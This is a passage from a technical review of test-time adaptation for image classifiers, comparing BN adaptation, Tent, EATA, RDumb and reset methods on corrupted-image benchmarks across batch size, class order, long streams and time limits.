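For BN adaptation, a larger batch gives a better estimate of the normalization statistics. Tent also takes one gradient step per batch, so for a fixed number of images, a larger batch means fewer steps. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested three batch sizes on six of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at levels 3 and 5, where the source model's mean accuracy was 68.51%. The update counts in the table follow from the 10,000 images in each condition.

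| Batch size | Updates per condition | BN adaptation | Tent | Tent's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 313 | 82.27% | 83.82% | 1.55 |
| 128 | 79 | 83.35% | 85.06% | 1.71 |
| 512 | 20 | 83.62% | 84.77% | 1.15 |

BN adaptation improved with batch size in all 12 conditions. Tent did so in only five, and in the other seven its accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128. Under contrast at level 5, for example, it scored 88.30%, 88.38% and 87.79%. Larger batches mean fewer updates, which could plausibly explain the drop, but Guha Majumdar and Saha stress that they have not confirmed this. Taking four gradient steps on each batch of 512 would test it, since that gives about as many steps as batches of 128 do. If Tent's accuracy then rose above 85.06%, the lack of updates would be the likely explanation.

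The differences between batch sizes here are about as large as many published differences between methods, so it is hard to compare a method that uses batches of 64 with one that uses 200. Hardware often limits the choice. Boudiaf and colleagues found that, with ResNet-50, methods that update the network did not fit on an 11-gigabyte graphics card when batches exceeded 128 images. With a vision transformer, 16 images filled the memory.

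### Why a batch from one class goes wrong

BN adaptation relies on the corruption being the only thing the images in a batch have in common. If they also share a class, normalization removes evidence of the class too. Suppose a channel responds to webbed feet, with a value of about 2 for frogs and 0 for cars, and the next layer uses a positive normalized value as evidence of a frog. In a batch of only frogs, subtracting the batch mean moves the channel's values to around 0, so the next layer loses that evidence.

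| Batch | Values before BN | Mean | Standard deviation | Values after BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two frogs, two cars | 2.1, 1.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, −0.9, −1.1 |
| Four frogs | 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Four cars | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

In the mixed batch, the sign of the output separates frogs from cars. The batch of four frogs and the batch of four cars produce identical outputs, so the next layer receives the same input from both. Stored statistics with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would have given every frog a value near 1.

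A batch of one image always contains only one class. BN subtracts each channel's average over that image, which removes the overall strength of a pattern and leaves only its variation across the image. This loses class information, and the statistics are also noisy because they come from a single image.

Minimizing entropy adds a second problem. If several batches in a row contain only frogs, Tent can lower the entropy by pushing every prediction toward "frog". Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with a decision boundary between two groups of points. Batches from one group push the boundary away from that group until it passes the other group, so points from the other group are misclassified when they arrive.

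An evaluator can accidentally create batches with only a few classes. Test code usually reads images in their stored order, and ImageNet-C stores them in one folder per class. With 50 images per class, an unshuffled batch of 64 contains two or three classes. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images for this reason.

### Experiments with ordered classes

In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) ran a ResNet-18 on shuffled and ordered streams at severity level 5, with batches of 64. For CIFAR-10-C, they drew the order from a Dirichlet distribution with δ = 0.1, where a smaller δ clusters images of the same class more tightly. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for this procedure, so they sorted it by class. The table shows error rates.

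| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, clustered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| BN adaptation | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

On CIFAR-10-C, BN adaptation halves the error on the shuffled stream but raises it by 31 points on the clustered one. BN adaptation changes only the batch-norm statistics, so they must cause the increase. On ImageNet-C, Tent's errors match those of BN adaptation to the decimal place on both the shuffled and clustered streams. Tent's gradient steps apparently had no effect in those runs, so the results only show the effect of the statistics.

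The number of classes in the batch matters too. On CIFAR-100-C, with the same network design and batch size, BN adaptation had an error of 65.0% on the clustered stream, slightly better than the source model's 66.6%. With 100 classes in the dataset instead of ten, a batch probably still contained a fair variety of classes. Gong and colleagues found that most methods regained accuracy as the batch grew, because a longer stretch of the stream covers more classes.

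NOTE, the method of Gong and colleagues, combines a new normalization layer with a memory of 64 images, balanced by predicted class, that supplies the data for updates. The layer keeps the stored statistics unless an image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. They put this layer into the network during training, which fully test-time adaptation does not allow. On the clustered CIFAR-10-C stream, the layer alone lowers the error from 42.3% to 24.6%, and the rest of the method lowers it to 21.1%. The layer thus accounts for more than four-fifths of NOTE's large gain over the source model.

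The same failure appears in a natural image sequence, frames from a moving car (the KITTI dataset) with synthetic rain. The source model had an error of 12.3%, BN adaptation 35.4% and Tent 39.6%. LAME had an error of 11.3% and NOTE 10.9%, but the standard deviations over three runs were 2 to 4 points, so neither is clearly better than the source model.

Classes and corruptions can also change at the same time. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, joined the 15 level 5 corruptions into one stream without resets and clustered the classes with δ = 0.1. Their method, RoTTA, normalizes with slowly changing statistics, which it updates from a class-balanced memory of recent, confident images. These are the error rates:

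| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| BN adaptation | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| LAME | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

NOTE keeps a class-balanced memory, but it still got worse on CIFAR-100-C as the corruptions changed. When Yuan and colleagues replaced RoTTA's slowly updated statistics with those of the current batch, its error on CIFAR-10-C rose to 75.4%, almost the same as for BN adaptation alone. Good statistics are not enough on their own, since the error was 78.2% when plain entropy minimization replaced RoTTA's training rule.

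LAME does better on ordered streams, as expected from its design. In tests by Boudiaf and colleagues on sorted photographs and on video, it gained 6.7 points on average and up to 15. It also helped on shuffled images whose classes followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few classes supply most of the images. The methods that update the network did not improve on the source model in that test.

LAME's gain on a sorted stream comes mostly from the order, though, so it is little evidence of how well the method handles noise or fog. A completely sorted stream is also an extreme case. Niu and colleagues varied the share of the dominant class at each point in the stream and found that Tent's accuracy with a ResNet-50 with BN layers fell further as that share grew.

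Another approach is to estimate the class mix of each batch. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes a method called ROID, which averages the predicted probabilities over the batch to get a share p̂ for each class, then smooths it to (p̂ + γ)/(1 + γC), where C is the number of classes. Suppose there are ten classes and frogs have an average probability of 0.91. With γ = 0.1, the smoothed share is 0.51, and with γ = 10 it is 0.11, close to an equal share. ROID smooths strongly when the batch looks balanced, so that chance differences do not favour any class.

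### Batches with several corruptions

A batch with a good mix of classes can also contain several corruptions. Suppose noise raises a channel's mean to 0.8 and fog lowers it to 0. In a batch with equal numbers of noisy and foggy images, the mean is 0.4. After BN subtracts it, the channel's mean is still 0.4 too high for the noisy images and 0.4 too low for the foggy ones.

Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severity levels of ImageNet-C together and found that BN adaptation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. With separate statistics for each combination of corruption and severity, it lowers the error by 11.5 points, so nearly all of that gain depends on keeping the combinations apart.

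Tent's results depend on the severity level. With all 15 corruptions mixed at level 3, Niu and colleagues measured 41.1% accuracy for Tent on the usual ResNet-50, compared with 39.7% for the source model. At level 5, Tent's accuracy was 2.3%. Part of the loss at level 5 may be due to the length of the stream, which has 750,000 images and no resets. EATA, which skips uncertain images, still gained 12.9 points at level 3 and 8.8 at level 5.

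### Networks without batch normalization

Group normalization and layer normalization do not depend on the other images in the batch. Niu and colleagues compared three networks at level 5 in the three difficult settings. The table shows mean accuracy.

| Network | Method | Class order | One image at a time | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
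| | Tent | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | EATA | 0.9% | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Source model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| | EATA | 31.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| | SAR | 37.2% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer norm | Source model | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| | Tent | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |
| | EATA | 49.9% | 46.6% | 55.7% |
| | SAR | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% |

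On the network with batch normalization (BN) layers, Tent and EATA get 0.1% accuracy when each batch holds a single image, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. In a separate test with Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy on this network fell sharply when batches had fewer than eight images.

Changing the normalization removes the dependence on the batch, but entropy steps can still lower accuracy. On the group-norm ResNet-50, Tent scored below the source model in all three settings, and also at level 5 with balanced classes, where it works well on the batch-norm version. The averages hide large differences between corruptions. With images in class order, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 29.1% to 54.4% under defocus blur but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% under shot noise. The effect also depends on severity. On mixed corruptions at level 3, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy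 from 53.8% to 70.2%.

MEMO and DDA treat each image separately, so their mean accuracies on the batch-norm network, about 24% and 27%, barely changed between the settings.

Group normalization does worse than adapted batch normalization when batches are large and well mixed. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization and measured an mCE of 72.4%, which is better than the batch-norm version without adaptation (76.7%) but much worse than that version after BN adaptation (62.2%). Group norm is therefore the safer choice only when batches are unpredictable.

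Recent work still reports gains in these settings. Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalization parameters at once, push the copies apart and combine their predictions. On ImageNet-C, with group-norm and layer-norm networks, they report beating earlier methods by 3 to 4 points for mixed corruptions, 2 to 3 for single images and 1 to 2.5 for changing class mixes. For single images, a plain ensemble of copies already beat DeYO by 2.23 points on the transformer, so most of that gain seems to come from combining several models. Since DeYO's accuracy can vary so much between runs in this setting, confirming gains of this size requires repeated runs with different image orders.

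### Does adaptation fit the benchmark?

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C images, and they score each image on its own. Their benchmark is meant to test how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not prepared for. Tent trains on the test images by taking gradient steps, though it uses no labels. BN adaptation changes no weights, but it normally uses many test images at once.

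Schneider and colleagues reply that many deployed systems encounter the same corruption repeatedly, as a car does in a sandstorm. They propose extra scores that allow adaptation to eight images or to the full set of 50,000. Adapting to even a single image can lower the mCE, so some adaptation is also possible under the original rule of one image at a time.

Their argument holds for the corruption, but the usual protocol also assumes a fixed severity level and an even mix of classes. Each condition has exactly 50 images per class, and the evaluator shuffles them. The car in the sandstorm sees the same road and vehicles for minutes at a time. On the KITTI frames, where rain lasted but the scenes changed slowly, BN adaptation almost tripled the error. Which side is right about a deployment therefore depends on whether neighbouring images share a corruption and whether their classes vary.

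| Deployment | Corruptions in a batch | Classes in a batch | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of photographs from one scanner | the same | varied, and the operator can shuffle them | large shuffled batches, one condition at a time |
| Online service for photographs from many users | mixed | varied | single images or mixed corruptions |
| Car camera | the same for a while, then different | similar from frame to frame | ordered classes, changing corruptions, no resets |
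| Factory camera that sees mostly one product | the same | mostly one class | imbalanced classes |
| Alarm that has to classify the first image after a change | unknown | one image | single images, as in the original benchmark |

Single-image scoring also suits systems that must give repeatable answers. A model that uses batch statistics can label the noisy frog image a frog in one batch and a lizard in the next, and that inconsistency would be hard to defend in a medical report or a legal dispute.

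## Running a long stream: resets, collapse and processing time

In the usual ImageNet-C protocol, Tent takes at most 782 gradient steps before the evaluator reloads the source model. Under this protocol, Tent raises ResNet-50's mean accuracy at severity level 5 from 18.0% to 42.6%. When Press and colleagues joined the same 15 sets of corrupted images into one stream and never reloaded the source model, Tent's accuracy over the whole stream was 15.6%.

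Press and colleagues call this collapse, meaning that the adapted model's accuracy has fallen below the source model's. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use "model collapse" more narrowly, for a model that predicts only a few classes whatever the input. Predicting so few classes almost always pushes accuracy below the source model's, but accuracy can also fall that far while the model still predicts many classes. "Collapse" has the broader meaning here.

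### How entropy steps drift towards a few classes

If a gradient step could change the class scores (logits) of one image directly, lowering the entropy H would change the score of class k by

Δz_k = η · p_k · (ln p_k + H)

where p_k is the probability of class k and η is the learning rate. Suppose the noisy frog gets 0.40 for "frog", 0.35 for "lizard" and 0.25 for "toad", so that H is 1.08. The three scores then change by +0.066η, +0.011η and −0.076η. The leading class always gains the most, whether or not it is right.

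Tent changes the scores only through γ and β, which all images share. If noise makes many different images look slightly like lizards, each of them pushes γ and β towards "lizard", and the network then predicts "lizard" for a few more images in the next batch. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces collapse to this kind of bias by comparing the classes a network predicts before and after entropy minimization. When the evaluator reloads the source model after each condition, the bias usually hasn't grown much by then, but on a joined stream it carries over to the next corruption.

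If the same class is the top prediction for every image in a batch, low entropy guarantees that its average probability is high. The top probability of any prediction is at least e^(−H), where H is the prediction's entropy in nats, so the shared class's average probability is at least e to the minus the mean entropy. That minimum is about 37% at a mean entropy of 1.0 and about 82% at 0.2. *CAMA* (2026) proves a similar result for vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to text. It adds that entropy minimization tends to keep the shared class on top, because each step raises the top score most.

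Entropy can also fall without any change in the predicted classes. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists inflated logits as a second trivial solution, alongside a single dominant class. With two classes, doubling logits of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 cuts the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37 but doesn't change the prediction. Inflated logits don't lower accuracy by themselves, but they make falling entropy an even less useful sign of progress.

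Press and colleagues reproduced both successful adaptation and collapse in a very small model with one BN layer and one linear layer. The model separates two clouds of points in a plane, and Tent adjusts only the BN scales. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. When they raised the main noise setting from 4 to 25, accuracy rose at first, then fell as Tent kept adapting. The noise ran mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, and it spread the points so widely that a classifier could become very confident by relying on it. Tent therefore moved past the accurate solution to one that was more confident but less accurate.

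The toy model also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing. Press and colleagues saw this growth in a ResNet-50, but only well after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size can't be used as an early warning.

### The joined stream and CCC

The joined stream has 750,000 images, or about 11,700 batches of 64. Press and colleagues suspected that it was too short to show every collapse. The stream's difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, which makes a slow decline hard to see. Their CCC benchmark keeps the difficulty roughly constant and uses runs of 7.5 million images. Each of its three difficulty levels has nine runs, one for each combination of three transition speeds and three corruption orders. The table shows mean accuracy for ResNet-50.

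| Method | Joined stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN adaptation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA, a method for continual streams, restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. RDumb runs ETA (EATA without the penalty) and fully resets the model every 1,000 steps.

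On the joined stream, Tent's result varied by about 3.5 points over ten corruption orders, so its deficit of 2.4 points is not very clear, but on CCC there is no doubt about the deficit. ETA is more worrying because it looks like one of the best methods on the joined stream but is close to random guessing on CCC-Medium.

The extra length cannot fully explain ETA's low accuracy. If ETA averages 1.1% over the run, it can have stayed at or above the source model's 17.3% for at most 6% of the images, or about 480,000. The joined stream has more images than that, and ETA did well on it. The joined stream's easier corruptions may have helped. On brightness, for example, the source model classifies 59% of images correctly even at level 5, so confident predictions there are much more often correct.

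BN adaptation cannot drift, so it is a useful second reference on long streams. ETA's 41.4% accuracy on CCC-Easy is well above the source model's and does not count as collapse, but it is below the 42.6% that BN adaptation reaches without gradient steps.

Results also depend on the network. With a vision transformer, EATA was more accurate than the source model on the joined stream (44.4% against 40.1%) but less accurate on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb reached 50.2%. Raising EATA's penalty strength from 2,000 to 4,000 lowered its accuracy further, to 16.5%.

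Lim and colleagues later reran several of these methods on CCC with their own code base.

| Method | CCC-Medium, Press | CCC-Medium, Lim | CCC-Hard, Press | CCC-Hard, Lim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 1.1% | 19.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| EATA | 35.4% | 39.2% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| RDumb | 38.9% | 39.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

RDumb's results in the two sets of runs agree to within about half a point. Without resets, ETA differs by 18 points on CCC-Medium, and EATA collapses on CCC-Hard in one set but not the other. Part of EATA's difference may come from its penalty, because Press and colleagues estimated the importance of each weight on the first 2,000 images of the stream instead of on clean images. Small differences in setup can grow over 117,000 steps, so a single long run without resets is weak evidence for or against a method.

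Lim and colleagues also tracked how often ETA predicted ten particular classes on CCC-Hard, where all classes are equally common. The predictions were diverse at first, but the diversity dropped abruptly, and eventually ETA never predicted any of the ten. This check doesn't require labels, as long as the true class mix is roughly known.

### A CIFAR-10-C stream that does not collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent without resets and saw no collapse. Their stream has 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C at level 5, in blocks of 32, and covers six corruptions. Gaussian noise and motion blur each occur in two blocks, with 160 batches of other corruptions between the first and the second. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% on the first block of Gaussian noise to 76.37% on the second, and from 86.52% to 86.67% on motion blur.

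This does not conflict with the CCC results, because the stream is only 256 steps long. The joined stream has about 46 times as many batches, and a CCC run has about 460 times as many. The short run can show only that Tent survives for 256 steps, and Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to that length.

Whether Tent collapses depends on the dataset as well as the length of the stream. Press and colleagues ran Tent on an endless sequence of level 5 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and found no collapse even after 100 million images. Most of the confident predictions that Tent reinforces there are probably correct, because the dataset has only ten classes and the source model is right on more than half of the images. A longer run on CIFAR-10-C would therefore be a poor substitute for one on ImageNet-C. The stability also depends on shuffled classes, since Tent did collapse when Yuan and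 colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10-C stream with clustered classes.

Tent's two-point improvement on Gaussian noise also needs some caution. BN adaptation, which keeps no memory, scored exactly 72.46% on both blocks of Gaussian noise and 85.94% on both blocks of motion blur. The simplest explanation is that the second blocks contained the same images as the first, in which case Tent may have gained from having already trained on them.

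### Resetting on a schedule

RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On each held-out corruption and level, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps, so accuracy recovers during roughly the first fifth of each cycle and stays near its best for the rest.

Press and colleagues chose the interval on a 750,000-image stream made from the four held-out corruptions at level 5.

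| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Resetting too often lowers accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late, and anything from 500 to 2,000 steps works about equally well here. The reset interval is also close to the 782 steps per condition in the usual protocol. Niu and colleagues report 48.1% accuracy at level 5 for ETA with a reset at every change of corruption, while RDumb gets 46.5% on the joined stream. Not knowing when the corruption changes therefore seems to lower accuracy by less than two points, although the two figures come from different experiments.

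Resets limit how much accuracy a model loses on a long stream, but they don't guarantee a gain over the source model. On CCC-Hard with a Swin transformer, RDumb reached 8.0% accuracy, below the source model's 9.3%. Still, RDumb is so simple that every new method for long streams should have to beat it.

### Resetting when something changes

Resetting the model on a fixed schedule can discard useful updates or leave a damaged model running for hundreds of batches. Several recent methods instead trigger resets based on the model's own predictions.

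*RDumb++* (Mishra, January 2026) keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction entropy H, and resets the model when |H − μ| / σ exceeds a threshold k. For example, with a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and k = 2.5, the model resets when the entropy leaves the range from 1.5 to 2.5. A second version monitors the Kullback–Leibler divergence between current and earlier predictions. Each version can restore the source weights fully or move the current weights partway back to them. The table shows accuracy on CCC-Medium, where a higher transition number means slower change.

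| Method | Speed 1,000 | Speed 2,000 | Speed 5,000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Entropy trigger, partial reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Divergence trigger, partial reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

The best version gains 2.6 points over RDumb on average, with a gain of 5.7 points at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest. The paper gives its average gain as 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another, but the table supports the lower range. Partial resets add almost nothing on average.

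These runs have one million images each, compared with 7.5 million in the original benchmark, so they are weaker evidence about very long use. Mishra also compared thresholds on CCC-Medium, where accuracy fell from 44.2% at k = 2.5 to 42.8% at k = 3.0, so about half of the gain over RDumb depends on a good threshold. A more basic problem is that a jump in entropy shows that the images or the predictions have changed, but doesn't show that the model has gone wrong. In a slow collapse, the running mean could also follow the entropy down, so that no reset is ever triggered.

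Lim and colleagues monitor the mix of predicted classes instead. Their method, ASR, averages the logits over a batch, converts the average into probabilities p̂, and computes a concentration score

C = Σ p̂_c ln p̂_c

C is the negative entropy of p̂, so it rises as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. ASR resets when C rises above its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and restores more of them the further C has risen. In a 15-layer network, a reset share of one half restores the last eight layers. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards values that were useful earlier in adaptation.

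The table compares ASR with fixed resets on CCC, using ResNet-50 and two underlying methods. The second method, ROID, already blends its weights with the source model's.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA with fixed resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID alone | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
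| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Lim and colleagues describe the last result on CCC-Hard as a 44% improvement, or 6.8 percentage points. The gains on the easier streams are 2 to 3 points. They tuned the method on part of a held-out CCC-Hard stream, the same difficulty level that shows the largest gain.

Resetting at fixed intervals does worst when corruptions change at irregular times. In a version of CCC-Hard where each corruption lasts for a random 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, ROID's accuracy was 16.5% alone, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with ASR. Full resets also discard knowledge that could help when a corruption returns. When Lim and colleagues cycled through four hard ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy went from 35.6% on the first cycle to 35.8% on the last with fixed resets, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR.

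Without labels, ASR cannot distinguish a model that wrongly predicts mostly frogs from a camera that really sees mostly frogs. Lim and colleagues reply that the running average adjusts to a lasting imbalance and that an unnecessary reset does little harm, and ASR did hold up on their streams with clustered classes. However, ASR is very sensitive to the exact score used. When they averaged the probabilities over the batch instead of the logits, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.69%. They also tested the trigger by replacing it with a fixed interval, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average. This test is less informative than it could be because the interval was 20,000 steps, 20 times as long as RDumb's.

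A method can also store old adaptations instead of deleting them. The continual version of IMSE describes each corruption by the mean and variance of the transformer's early features. When these change sharply, it saves the current singular values and loads those from the most similar earlier corruption. Baek and colleagues report that it beats earlier methods by 3.4 points on a continual stream and by 2.4 points when severity rises and falls gradually. Their continual stream has 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth of the usual number, so it tests how fast the method adapts more than whether it eventually collapses.

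### When the stream does not wait

All the results so far assume that the next batch arrives only when the method has finished with the last one, but a camera keeps producing images while the method runs. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) has batches arrive at a constant rate, set by the time the source model needs to classify one batch. It divides a method's processing time by this interval and rounds up to get k. The method then adapts on one batch in every k, and the most recently adapted model classifies the others without changing.

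Suppose the source model needs 40 milliseconds per batch and Tent needs 100. The ratio is 2.5, which rounds up to 3. Tent starts on the first batch at time 0 and is still busy when the second and third arrive at 40 and 80 milliseconds, so those two get predictions but produce no update. Tent adapts again on the fourth batch, at 120 milliseconds. In one condition, it adapts on 261 of the 782 batches.

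The table shows mean error at severity level 5 for ResNet-50, with the model reset before each corruption. SHOT updates the whole feature extractor to make each prediction confident while keeping the predicted classes diverse.

| Method | Adapts on one batch in | Error, stream waits | Error, stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
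| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| BN adaptation | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

EATA stays first, but SAR drops from second to fourth and SHOT rises from fourth to second. DDA would still be processing its first batch when the last one arrived, so its error is the same as the source model's. BN adaptation overtakes CoTTA and DDA. According to the paper's text, it also overtakes SAR, but SAR's reported error is still 3.3 points lower.

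The ranking of methods depends on how fast batches arrive. Among five methods, SAR was second best at an eighth of the original rate or slower, and second worst at half the original rate or faster.

On a stream without resets, missing some updates can lower a method's error. Alfarra and colleagues joined the level 5 corruptions into one stream, in 11 different orders. Tent's mean error was 84.6% when the stream paused for each update and 65.6% when it did not, because Tent then made only a third as many updates and moved less far towards collapse. The error of ETA, which already skips uncertain images, rose from 56.4% to 57.7%. A time limit can therefore make an unstable method look more stable than it is, and faster hardware could bring the collapse back.

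The protocol assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the skipped batches without adding processing time. Alfarra and colleagues also tested a single model, assigning random guesses to every batch that arrived while the model was still processing an earlier one. In that test, Tent's error was 87.0% and EATA's was 85.3%, both worse than the source model's 82.0%, while BN adaptation stayed at 66.7%.

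### Putting a value on late answers

*Tempora*, published in February 2026, builds on the single-model version and criticises two details of the original rule. Because the rule rounds up, a method that needs 101 milliseconds per batch misses as many batches as one that needs 200 when batches arrive every 100 milliseconds. A method that finishes just after a batch arrives also has to wait for the next one. *Tempora* therefore adds a buffer that holds one waiting batch. For AdaBN, a form of BN adaptation that takes 41.1 milliseconds per batch when batches arrive every 39.9, the buffer raises the share of batches that get an answer from 50% to 97%. AdaBN's score rises from 15.9%, below the source model, to 30.8%, the best of all methods tested.

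The framework has three ways of scoring a method, for three kinds of use.

Under a hard deadline, a batch that the model misses counts as zero, so the score is the share of batches served times the accuracy on those batches. At an interval of 39.9 milliseconds, ETA serves 41.0% of the batches with 45.6% accuracy, for a score of 18.7%.

**Declining value.** A user waits for every answer, but a late one is worth less. If d is the extra delay, λ the source model's normal time and T the waiting time at which an answer loses half its value, each batch's accuracy is multiplied by

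κ = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

Tent adds about 57 milliseconds to the baseline processing time of λ = 39.9 milliseconds. The score is accuracy multiplied by κ, which depends on T. With T = 50, κ is 0.15, so Tent's 42.9% accuracy gives a score of 6.5%. With T = 1,000, κ is 0.94 and the score is 40.5%.

On a battery-powered drone, a single delay may not matter, but the total extra time available for adaptation is limited. Under a **total budget**, the method adapts until that time runs out and then continues with frozen weights. The score is the accuracy over both phases.

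Three of the nine methods in *Tempora* take no gradient steps: AdaBN, LAME and NEO, which subtracts a running mean from the features before the last layer. The other six are Tent, ETA, SAR, DeYO, a variant of SHOT called SHOT-IM, and CMF, which pulls its weights back towards the source model after every step. The table shows mean scores for some of these methods, using ResNet-50 at severity level 5.

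| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No time limit | Deadline, batch every 39.9 ms | Deadline, every 79.8 ms | Deadline, every 159.6 ms | Value halves at 50 ms | Value halves at 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 28.4% | 31.6% |
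| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% | 7.2% | 41.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1% | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% | 2.7% | 30.9% |

Without a time limit, CMF has the best mean accuracy and wins on ten of the 15 corruptions. When each corruption is tested at 16 time settings, CMF wins only 29 of the 240 comparisons and falls below the source model in 79. ETA wins on none of the corruptions without a limit, but it wins 103 of the 240 comparisons, mostly under moderate time limits. Its accuracy is less than a point below CMF's, and it takes about 60% as long to run. AdaBN usually wins under the tightest time limits.

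Under hard deadlines, a method's accuracy is roughly its accuracy without deadlines multiplied by the share of batches it serves. If batches arrive every γ milliseconds and the method needs δ milliseconds per batch, that share is about γ/δ, up to a maximum of 1. For ETA with batches arriving every 79.8 milliseconds, this gives 0.82 × 48.4% = 39.5%, close to the measured 39.2%. When batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, SAR serves about a fifth of them, so it would trail AdaBN even if all its predictions were correct.

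With a budget of one extra second per corruption, Tent adapts on 18 of 781 batches and then freezes, and its accuracy on the remaining batches is 0.1%. The main cause is that the frozen BN layers switch from batch statistics to running averages from those few batches, which are not yet reliable; the entropy steps matter less. SHOT-IM starts its running averages from the source model's statistics and keeps an accuracy of 32.2%. Computing fresh statistics adds only about one millisecond per batch, so a frozen Tent could continue to do so and would probably stay near AdaBN's 31.7%.

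*Tempora* uses default settings, shuffled images and a reset before each corruption, so its rankings don't account for collapse. The timings also depend on the device. On a Raspberry Pi, where gradient steps take relatively longer, the mix of winning methods changes, so δ has to be measured on the hardware that will run the model.

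## Choosing learning rates and thresholds without test labels

Most of the results so far use settings chosen in advance, such as Tent's learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet. In ordinary training, a developer tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the best accuracy on labelled validation images. At test time there are no labels, so the developer can't compare accuracy. Each update also affects every later batch, so if the learning rate is too high for the first hundred batches, lowering it afterwards doesn't repair the weights.

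### How much the settings matter

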